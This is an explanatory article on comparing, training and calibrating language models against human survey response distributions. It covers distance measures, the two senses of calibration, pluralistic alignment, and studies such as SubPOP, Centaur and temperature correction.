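# Human survey answers as training and calibration targets for language models, and the risk of importing human biases

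## Survey answers as distributions, and what it means to match them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each answer. A survey gives the share of respondents who chose each answer, so researchers can compare the two distributions. They can also train or adjust a model until its distribution matches the survey's. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for survey respondents. Others want an assistant that gives less confident answers where people disagree, or use the comparison to look for slants that a developer's training has added. But people are sometimes mistaken, misreport themselves or hold unjust views, and a model that copies their answers may copy these faults too. Researchers therefore disagree over whether to train on human answers, to use them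 only to correct a model's estimates, or to give up human-likeness as a goal.

### One question and its answers

In December 2018 the Pew Research Center asked US adults what priority they would give to more spending on education if they were deciding what the federal government should do for future generations. Jo (2026) reports in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. These four shares are the question's response distribution. Distributional matching, which papers usually call distributional alignment, means bringing the distribution of a model's answers close to this one.

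"People" here always means a particular target population. According to Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers*, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans chose "top priority". A model that puts 54% on that answer matches the national figure but is 12 points too low for Democrats and 18 points too high for Republicans.

Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019) surveyed a sample of 2,524 people from a standing panel. Pew selected every panel member without internet access and 57% of those with a high-school education or less, but only 4% of the members who were easiest to find. A raw count would therefore give the first two groups far too much influence. To correct this, Pew gives each respondent a survey weight. The weight starts from the person's chance of selection, so that, other things being equal, someone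 from the 4% group counts for 25 times as much as someone without internet access. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample resembles the adult population in age, education, race, party affiliation and several other characteristics.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from Pew's panel into a test set for language models called OpinionQA. They write the response distribution to a question $q$ as

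$$D(q) = \sum_h w_h F(h,q), \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1,$$

where $F(h,q)$ records respondent $h$'s answer (1 for the option chosen, 0 for the rest) and $w_h$ is that respondent's weight.

The target is thus an estimate, with a sampling error that Pew puts at plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, so a model that puts 52% on "top priority" may be as accurate as one that puts 54% on it. Weighting corrects only the imbalances pollsters know about, and Pew's cumulative response rate, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or left it, was 5.3%.

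### What a match is worth depends on the question

The education item asks for an opinion, so it has no correct answer in the way a sum does, and a model that matches the public on it is only representative. Even that is not always desirable, because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, matching some groups closely would mean matching racist views. They offer OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

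Other survey questions have a correct answer. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), for example, asks how much money will be in a savings account after two years if it starts with €2,000 and earns 10% a year. To match human answers to such questions, a model has to make the same mistakes as people, in the same proportions.

Forecasts will turn out to be right or wrong, but they can't be checked yet. In the same 2018 survey, Pew Research Center found that 82% of adults expected that within 30 years robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work humans do today. A model that reproduces this figure matches what Americans expected, but that doesn't show whether they were right.

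SHARE also includes a question about how often respondents exercise vigorously. Each respondent has a true answer, but the pollster sees only the reported one. A model that matches the reported answers therefore reproduces any response bias in them, meaning any systematic difference between what respondents report and what they think or do. An assistant does not exercise, so the question makes sense for it only as a question about somebody else.

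In some labelling tasks, annotators sort ambiguous texts into categories. In natural language inference, for instance, they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of several thousand disputed examples. If 60 careful readers take a sentence one way and 40 another, that split is arguably the best description of the sentence, and matching human answers is easiest to justify in such cases. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes a practical use, a classifier that withholds its answer when its probabilities are far from the crowd's.

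### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The human side of the comparison comes from counting. On the model's side there is a choice.

Santurkar and colleagues use option probabilities. They give the model a question with lettered answers and take the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. A result might be 70% for A, 20% for B, 8% for C and 2% for D. They handle refusals separately. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with public opinion in twelve Asian countries and territories, also uses option probabilities.

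Repeated sampling works more like a poll. Researchers ask the model for a single answer many times and count the results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) samples five answers per question with some randomness, or asks each of five paraphrases once. Five answers give only a coarse estimate, because each option's share must be a multiple of 20%. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead have the model write 30 answers in a row.

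The remaining method is to ask the model directly what percentage of the population would choose each option. The percentages it gives are its stated distribution, and they can be quite repeatable. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open models distribute travellers' preferences across 300 American airports. A model's top airports stabilised quickly as they repeated the request, but differed from one model to another.

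Option probabilities and sampling measure what the model itself answers when asked a question, while a stated distribution is its claim about how other people answer. The two can differ. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found different top answers on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, averaged over three models.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model answers the education question with 90% on "top priority", 10% on "important" and nothing on the other two options. How far is this distribution from the public's?

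Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|.$$

Total variation is the fraction of answers that would have to change for one distribution to become the other. The differences here are 36.2, 24.0, 8.2 and 3.9 points, and half their sum is about 36 points, or 0.36.

Order plays no part in that figure, and survey answers usually have one. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a public that unanimously answers "a great deal". One model puts everything on "a fair amount" and another everything on "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, although the first model is plainly nearer. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least probability that must be moved times how far it has to travel along the answer scale. For options one step apart it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

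$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Big|\sum_{i\le k}P_i - \sum_{i\le k}Q_i\Big|.$$

In the example, the model puts about 36 percentage points too many on "top priority". Moving 24.0 of them one step, 8.2 two steps and 3.9 three steps gives a distance of 0.240 + 0.164 + 0.117, or about 0.52 scale steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is three steps, so papers commonly divide by three, which gives 0.17. Some then subtract the result from 1 and report an alignment score, here 0.83, where higher is better. These calculations assume that all steps are equal, but no one knows whether "a lower priority" is as far from "should not be done" as "a top priority" is from "important".

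Labels such as "follows" and "contradicts" have no such scale, and for these the Jensen-Shannon distance is common. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|M)=\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on which distribution comes first. In the example, it is 0.38. Without the square root, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here 0.14, so readers have to check which of the two a paper reports.

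The choice of measure can change which model looks better, as two more invented models show.

| Model's answers, from "top priority" to "should not be done" | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein, in steps | Wasserstein, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 / 0 / 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 18 / 34 / 8 / 40 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

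The last model predicts that two-fifths of Americans reject the spending outright, yet total variation ranks it level with the first. The middle model's prediction reflects no knowledge of the question and still scores fairly well. This is a hazard wherever the public is evenly divided. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well one model's stated distributions fitted their opinions, and Mongolia came second, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's happened to be nearly uniform.

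*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts a model's error into an equivalent number of respondents, which is easier for a pollster to interpret than a distance of 0.17. A random sample of $n$ respondents estimates the true shares $\theta_k$ with an expected squared error of $V/n$, where $V=\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$. A model with mean squared error $G$ is therefore worth $r = V/G$ respondents. On the education question, $V$ is about 0.59 and the 90/10/0/0 model's squared error is about 0.20, so asking three people at random would be about as accurate. The measure is meant for averages over many questions, and this single item only illustrates it. Of the sixteen models tested, the best was worth 23 respondents on 961 older survey questions and 49 on 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. Predicting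 equal shares for every option was worth 4. Current models therefore contain substantial information about public opinion, but on their own they are still much less accurate than a random sample of a thousand people.

### Two senses of calibration

"Calibrated" is a word to watch in this literature, because it has two meanings. A model has calibration to outcomes if the things to which it gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. It has calibration to people if it gives an answer 70% when about 70% of people choose it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, set the two out formally. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that a model gives to answer $c$ on item $x$, and $Y^*$ for the correct answer. Calibration to outcomes requires

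$$\Pr(Y^*=c \mid f(X)=q) = q_c,$$

which is a property of a whole batch of items, all those that receive the same probabilities $q$. Calibration to people requires

$$\Pr(Y=c \mid X=x) = f_c(x),$$

where $Y$ is the answer of a randomly chosen person, and a model can meet or fail this on a single item.

Baan and colleagues then show that a model can match human answers perfectly and still appear poorly calibrated. They imagine a predictor that reproduces the distribution of human labels on ChaosNLI exactly, and score it in the usual way, with the majority label as the correct one. Where 60 of 100 annotators agree, the predictor gives their label a probability of 0.6. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is right every time, but its confidence is much lower than its accuracy, which gives it an expected calibration error (the standard measure) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier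 of the time, scored better, at 0.14. Rescaling all of RoBERTa's probabilities, a common correction, cut this to 0.03 but barely changed its average total variation from the human labels, which fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

The critique concerns tasks where the majority label is a poor stand-in for truth. With forecasts, the opposite mistake is to treat the share of people who expect an event as the probability that it will happen. If 82% of adults expect robots to do much of today's work, a model perfectly calibrated to people puts 82% on those answers, regardless of how likely that outcome is.

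### Simulator and assistant

The two senses of calibration correspond to two uses of a model. People use a simulator to predict how others would answer a question, and an assistant to answer the question itself. The assistant's answer should be true or, on matters of value, defensible. The same model can serve as either, and on many questions the two uses do not conflict.

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a language model play individual SHARE respondents from France, Germany and Spain, all of them over 50. One question asked how much a savings account would hold after two years if it started with €2,000 and earned 10% interest a year. The correct answer is €2,420, but anyone who forgets that interest earns interest arrives at €2,400. When the model knew only seven facts about each person, such as age, income and education, it answered €2,420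 almost every time. That is the right answer for an assistant to give, but it simulated the respondents poorly. The total variation distance from their real answers was 0.58, which implies that only about four in ten got the sum right. Adding about 175 of each person's other survey answers to the prompt reduced the distance to 0.37. A conventional statistical model fitted to the survey reached 0.23, so people's errors were to some extent predictable. Garzón and colleagues used a fairly small language model because SHARE's privacy terms rule out commercial cloud services, but the same problem had appeared in earlier research. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which simulated participants also answered more accurately than people.

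A faithful simulator has to get this question wrong more often than not, while an assistant should never get it wrong. One model could still serve both purposes if it answered €2,420 when asked for the balance and "about 42%" when asked how many people over 50 would know it. The second reply is a stated distribution, which is a factual claim like any other. But a developer who trains the answer to the plain question has to choose between the two purposes, because a model has only one set of option probabilities for any one prompt and cannot put both 0.42 and 1 on €2,420.

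## The case for training models on human response distributions

People can disagree about the priority of education spending without being mistaken, and a developer should not train a model to treat their disagreement as an error. The usual way to turn a base model into an assistant, however, rewards it for the answers that human raters prefer on average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this treats disagreement as noise, when it is information about what people value.

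Some groups write far more of the ordinary training text than others. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) argue that surveys make better training data. Pollsters sample and weight respondents so that the results represent a population, and they record who gave each answer, which web text rarely does. Surveys also report the share of respondents who chose each option, so a model can learn how divided a group is as well as what most of its members think. Suh and colleagues want predictions that help researchers try out a questionnaire before the real survey or decide which groups to sample more heavily. They do not propose to replace human respondents.

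### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues want AI systems to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values and perspectives. They define three forms of pluralism.

A model with Overton pluralism gives every reasonable answer to a question in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A developer may add restrictions, such as safety rules. If asked about education spending, the model would present the case for making it a top priority and the case for putting other things first. If the developer counts too many answers as reasonable, the model will present weak positions as equal to strong ones.

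Steerable pluralism means a model can answer faithfully from whatever viewpoint someone asks for, such as that of a political party, a culture or a school of philosophy. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints to permit, and describing a viewpoint with a broad label can lead to stereotyped answers.

Distributional pluralism is the form of pluralism that surveys can measure directly. It requires a model's answers to match the distribution of answers in a reference population. Oddly, an assistant designed this way would give each user one opinion, as if drawn at random, and about one user in 25 would hear that the government should not spend more on education. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would show every user the same range of views. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to provide both forms of pluralism. They recommend the distributional form for simulating populations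 and piloting surveys, and advise against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. They also point out that such a model will voice a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that a general chatbot has no obvious reference population.

Even so, they go further than Santurkar and colleagues, who offered OpinionQA as a probe, and argue that in many cases developers should actively try to make models more pluralistic. Their measurements suggested that ordinary post-training makes models less pluralistic. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers to a set of international survey questions rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training. In early 2024 they knew of no training procedure designed to bring a model's distribution of answers closer to a population's. They thought training on survey data was promising,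 but could not say whether the benefit would carry over to questions outside the training set.

Their vocabulary has since become common, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to sort the field's methods. The Overton form now has dedicated training methods, such as the one in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a single small model to include several perspectives in its answer. Surveys matter most to the distributional form.

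### How the training works

Suh and colleagues developed the standard method at about the same time as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who described it in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. It starts with a prompt that names a group, such as people who live in the American South, and then gives a survey question with lettered options. The researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each option with the share of that group who chose it in the survey. They adjust the model slightly to reduce the difference, then move on to the next pair of group and question. To reduce the computation needed, they leave the model's original parameters unchanged and train a small number of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

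The difference that they minimise is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions $q$ and groups $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_{a} p_H(a\mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a\mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a\mid q,g)}\right].$$

Here $p_H$ is the share of the group that chose answer $a$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. Each term is weighted by the human share, and its logarithm grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero, so the penalty is severe when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. The imaginary model from earlier put 90% on "top priority", 10% on "important" and nothing on the other two options. Its forward KL divergence from the public is infinite, because 12% of adults chose an option to which it gave zero probability. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence,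 which weights each term by the model's probability. Options with zero model probability then add nothing, and the divergence is only 0.34 (using natural logarithms). Training on the forward version pushes a model to cover every common answer, at the risk of leaving some probability on answers that hardly anyone gives.

Splitting the logarithm shows what the model is learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H\|p_\theta)=\sum_a p_H(a)\log p_H(a)-\sum_a p_H(a)\log p_\theta(a).$$

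Training can change only the term containing $p_\theta$, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. A developer can therefore aim at the same optimum by training on individual people's answers, without computing a distribution. In a similar approach, Suh and colleagues repeated each question 50 or 100 times, with answers in proportion to the survey shares, and the resulting models were almost as accurate as the one trained on the shares themselves.

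Training on only the majority answer has a quite different optimum from training on the full distribution. The ideal model would put 100% on "top priority" for the education question, and a 54% majority would produce the same target as a 95% majority. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, training on the majority answer reduced the average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA only from 0.173 to 0.163, while training on the full distribution reduced it to 0.106. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models trained on the writing of different communities, shows the same problem. It picked a group's most common answer considerably more often than plain prompting did, but its distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess.

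The choice of loss is less settled. Suh and colleagues got about the same Wasserstein distance whether they trained on that distance or on forward KL. Cao and colleagues compared four losses and found forward KL the best, although they scored the models with a different measure. Forward KL also has the advantage of working for answers with no natural order.

### SubPOP

Suh and colleagues built a dataset, SubPOP, to test whether the training carries over to new questions. It contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each consisting of a group and its response distribution. The 3,229 training questions come from 53 rounds of Pew's panel survey, with answers from 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology and religion.

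They tested the models on two sets of questions. The first was a subset of OpinionQA, made up of 500 contentious questions from Pew survey rounds that they had kept out of training. Some of these questions covered subjects, such as guns, that the training rounds did not focus on. The second set was 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs with its own respondents and methods.

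Even a perfect model would not reach a distance of zero, because the survey shares are estimates from a sample. To find a realistic minimum, Suh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the real respondents and measured how far each new sample was from the original. The average distance was 0.031 on OpinionQA. For Llama-3-70B, the largest model they trained, training reduced the distance from 0.138 to 0.094. This reduction of 0.044 closed 41% of the 0.107 gap between the model's initial distance and the realistic minimum.

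| Model and test | Before training | After training | Between samples of real people | Uniform guess | Removable gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, OpinionQA | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.178 | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B, General Social Survey | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, OpinionQA | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.178 | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B, General Social Survey | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 | 0.208 | 49% |

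Before training, Llama-2-7B was barely better than a uniform guess. Afterwards it was more accurate than a model ten times its size that hadn't been given this training. The improvement on the General Social Survey was at least as large as on Pew's own questions, so the models had learned more than Pew's style. But the best model's predictions were still about three times as far from the public's answers as a fresh sample of people's answers would be.

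Prompting achieved much less. Suh and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the group's real response distributions on five similar questions before asking for its prediction, and the distance rose to 0.166. They suspect this was partly because the model had to write out its percentages in a rigid format.

A model might improve simply by moving towards the average American, regardless of the group in the prompt. To check for this, Suh and colleagues compared the answers of one education group with the model's predictions for another. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. Llama-2-7B showed no sign of this pattern before training but reproduced it afterwards, although its training data covered only two of the six education levels. Training also closed between 38% and 55% of the removable gap for four age bands, none of which had appeared as a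 group in the training data. It closed only 28% for respondents who gave their race as "other". Suh and colleagues think this category is too mixed for a model to infer its members' opinions from those of other groups.

More data would improve the results, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the total improvement. Extrapolating from the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B, another small model, would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07. With the same 22 groups, that would mean about 80,000 questions.

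### Countries and experiments

Cao and colleagues applied the method to whole countries. They used the World Values Survey, which asked the same questions in 65 countries, and trained seven models on answers to about 150 of those questions from 46 of the countries. A typical prompt asks how someone from Andorra would answer. Training reduced Llama3-8B-Instruct's average Wasserstein distance from 0.136 to 0.067 across five test sets with new questions, new countries or both. The distance was larger for new questions in familiar countries (0.073) than for familiar questions in new countries (0.060 or less). The trained models also improved on a Pew survey of global attitudes that was not used in training.

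A control experiment makes these results less impressive. Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each test prompt with another one at random, while still scoring the model against the right country. The trained model's average distance rose only from 0.067 to 0.076, so it kept nearly nine-tenths of its improvement over the untrained model. It had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, and only a little about particular countries. That is still useful to a survey researcher who wants a first guess, but much less useful to one who wants to know how Peru differs from Thailand. Cao and colleagues caution against using current models, trained or not, in place of surveys. They also stress that their models are specialised simulators, and that their study cannot show whether the same training would make a general-purpose assistant less biased.

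In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers. Their dataset, SocSci210, holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all run on nationally representative American samples. In a typical experiment, different participants read different texts and answer the same question, so researchers can measure the effect of the text. The model receives the text, the question and details about a participant such as age, race and income, and learns to predict that person's answer.

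They trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model, had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.205 from the real answers, about the same as the 0.203 of a uniform guess. Training reduced the distance to 0.151. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without this training, scored 0.174, or 0.161 with five examples in its prompt. Resampling the real participants gave a floor of 0.125, so training closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen's original distance and the floor. This is a larger fraction than in SubPOP, partly because the floor is much higher here.

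The same training made the model worse at predicting individuals. Its accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Kolluri and colleagues explain that matching the distribution conflicts with predicting individuals. If people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 4 is never off by more than three points and scores 71% on this measure, although it gets the distribution completely wrong. A model that reproduces the spread scores only 62%, because it often answers 2 for a person who said 6. When Kolluri and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer a person's real answer to the answer of someone with a different background, individual accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distance from the distribution was 0.181. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the two they need. For most experiments it is the distribution,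 because the effect of a text is a difference between groups of participants.

The model's predictions were much more accurate when it had been trained on part of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on three-quarters of the conditions (the different texts, for example) and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, below the floor of 0.090 for that test. The training data already showed how people had answered the same question under other conditions, so the model only had to predict how a new text would change the answers. When they held out questions instead of conditions, the distance fell to 0.125, which was still above the floor.

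### Doing better than the training sample

A researcher who has already asked 4,000 people a question could simply report their answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that earlier work had ignored this option. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large European, Chinese and global surveys and grouped together respondents who had given identical answers to five or six background questions. They then used the samples to estimate how each subgroup had answered in the full survey. The sample answers differed from the full survey by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. The standard training method reached 0.119 and 0.121 with two Qwen models and 0.139 with Llama3-8B, so it was at best slightly more accurate than the sample it was trained on.

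This shows that a model trained in the standard way adds little once a researcher has a few thousand real answers. It does not undermine SubPOP, which is meant to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

Distribution Shift Alignment, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, tries to get more out of the same sample. Their idea is that a model may not know how many people like sports cars but can still tell that younger people like them more than middle-aged people do. If age has the same effect everywhere, a large subgroup can help to correct the estimate for a small one. Write $x_0$ and $x_1$ for two ages, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for two combinations of all the other background answers. Then

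$$P(C\mid x_1,d_2)\;\propto\;P(C\mid x_0,d_2)\cdot\frac{P(C\mid x_1,d_1)}{P(C\mid x_0,d_1)},$$

where $C$ is the answer to the survey question. To take invented numbers, suppose that in cities 60% of young people and 40% of middle-aged people like sports cars. Being young then multiplies the share who like them by 1.5 and the share who don't by two-thirds. If 30% of middle-aged people in the countryside like sports cars, the two products are 0.45 and 0.47. Rescaled to add up to 1, they imply that about 49% of young people in the countryside like them, even if the sample contains hardly anyone of that description.

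The training has two stages. The first is much like the standard method, except that Huang and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL divergence. In the second, they take pairs of subgroups that differ in a single background answer and estimate the typical shift across all pairs that differ in the same way. They apply this shift to the prediction for the larger subgroup and train the model to give the result for the smaller one. In practice, they measure the shift by comparing the scores at each decile of the two distributions, which suits ordered answers better than the ratio above.

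The average distance fell to between 0.103 and 0.113, depending on the model. The method beat the raw sample in at least 94% of subgroups on every survey, compared with 48% to 63% for standard training. Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs 53% to 69% fewer respondents to reach a given accuracy. The advantage almost disappears when the sample is large. The method also assumes that background characteristics act independently, which is often false, although it still worked on real surveys where they are correlated.

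It is harder to say how much of this is due to the language model. Statisticians have long used regression models to improve estimates for small subgroups with data from large ones, and Huang and colleagues do not compare their method with such a model. The comparison matters because a conventional statistical model clearly outperformed the language model when Garzón and colleagues simulated older Europeans. Huang and colleagues' method also cannot correct faults in the questionnaire, because it estimates what a larger survey with the same questions would have found, including any response bias.

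### Reproducing human mistakes

A simulator has to copy people's errors, as the savings question showed. Psychologists often study these errors, and psychology is the field where researchers have trained models on human answers at the largest scale.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and transcribed them into ordinary language. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded human choices, so the model, named Centaur, learned to imitate the participants and not the experimenters' instructions. For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur assigned their actual choices a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared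 with 56% for the original Llama model. It also did better than psychologists' specialised models for those tasks in all but one experiment. Its scores on general AI benchmarks stayed about the same.

Some of Centaur's successes would count as failures in an assistant. In one experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in simple economic games. Like people, Centaur predicted humans better than the artificial agent, with 64% accuracy compared with 35%. Binz and colleagues also tested it on logic problems based on the American law school admission test. Its training included no experiments on logical reasoning but still improved its predictions of people's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

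Several critics deny that such results make Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs through entirely different processes. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory, but a weaker one to a simulator, which only has to behave as people do.

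Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that Centaur often fails to do even that. Their main objection is that predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is much easier than producing a whole series of human-like choices. For example, suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the one that pays out more often changes halfway through. People notice after a few trials and switch. A crude model that always repeats the person's previous choice will be right on nearly every trial, because people rarely switch, but it will never switch machines when it plays by itself.

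Namazova and colleagues ran this test with Centaur playing on its own. It never switched in some runs and seemed to choose at random in others. The untrained Llama model was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted to the reversal more as a person would. One weakness of the test is that the comparison data came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not real participants. The researchers used human data for two further tasks. In one, people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them, but Centaur did not, even though the task was in its training set. In the other, a card-sorting test that Centaur had not seen, it made many more errors than people do, so a simulator can also be wrong in ways that humans are not.

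Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reached a more favourable conclusion. On the same exploration task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and sought out information to a similar degree. The two teams looked at different features of behaviour, and a model can match people on one but not another.

The objection hardly applies to a single survey question, since the option probabilities are themselves the prediction. It could matter a good deal for a simulated respondent who fills in a whole questionnaire, with each answer added to the prompt for the next question. A model that predicts real people's answers well, given their earlier ones, might still drift into answers no person would give once it conditions only on its own.

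## The case for using human answers to correct a model's estimates instead of training it

Training on survey answers reduces a model's average error, but researchers still don't know how large the error is on any particular new question. Ye, Zhao and Wang object in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) that fine-tuning gives no statistical guarantee about the remaining errors, so nobody can say whether they are small enough for an important decision. Researchers can find out by asking some real people the new question. They can then subtract the model's error from its estimate without training the model at all. Supporters of this approach think human answers are too scarce to use mainly for training.

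### Changing the temperature

The simplest adjustments rescale a model's option probabilities, which are usually too concentrated. Liu and colleagues measured concentration with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share. Averaged over six models and three sets of survey questions, normalised entropy was 0.75 for human answers, 0.32 for option probabilities and 0.85 for stated distributions, which were slightly too flat.

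A setting called temperature, $T$, makes a distribution flatter or sharper:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 2, for example, changes a split of 90% to 10% into 75% to 25%. Temperatures below 1 make the split more extreme.

Jo tested temperature adjustment on a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Using the single temperature that worked best across the training questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Using the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires the human answers in advance, so 0.11 is only the best result that adjusting temperature could achieve. Fine-tuning reached 0.13 on new questions without seeing their human answers.

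The right temperature also depends on the model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that larger models put almost all their probability on one answer and needed higher temperatures to match people's answers to test questions. When Meister and colleagues fitted a temperature to each set of survey questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved much more than Llama-3-70B.

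Changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking, because it never changes the order of the options. One of the invented models from earlier gave the four answers on education spending probabilities of 18%, 34%, 8% and 40%. Its most likely answer was "should not be done", the public's least popular, and that stays its most likely answer at every temperature. Raising the temperature brings the model closer to the public only by moving it towards 25% for each option, which is still 0.88 scale steps from the public's answers. A moderate temperature also does not help much if a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model sampled at a temperature of 1 gave the maximum rating on every trial of one condition, while people's ratings varied.

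Temperature affects the average answer as well as the spread. When a distribution peaks at one end of the scale, flattening it pulls the average towards the middle. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports such shifts and finds that lowering the temperature worsened the match with real surveys.

### Learning a map from model answers to human ones

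A more flexible adjustment is to learn from past questions how a model's shares relate to human ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that predicts the human share for an option from the model's share. Suppose a model gives four answers 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while people choose them 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% of the time. This question supplies four training pairs: (0.60, 0.25), (0.20, 0.50), (0.20, 0.10) and (0, 0.15). For a new question, the method uses the regression to adjust each share separately, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

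Researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, using repeated sampling, paraphrased prompts and stated distributions. The correction improved the match with human answers in 95% of settings and raised the alignment score by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Stated distributions had less room to improve because they were already closer to the human answers. One to ten example distributions were often enough to train the regression used for the correction.

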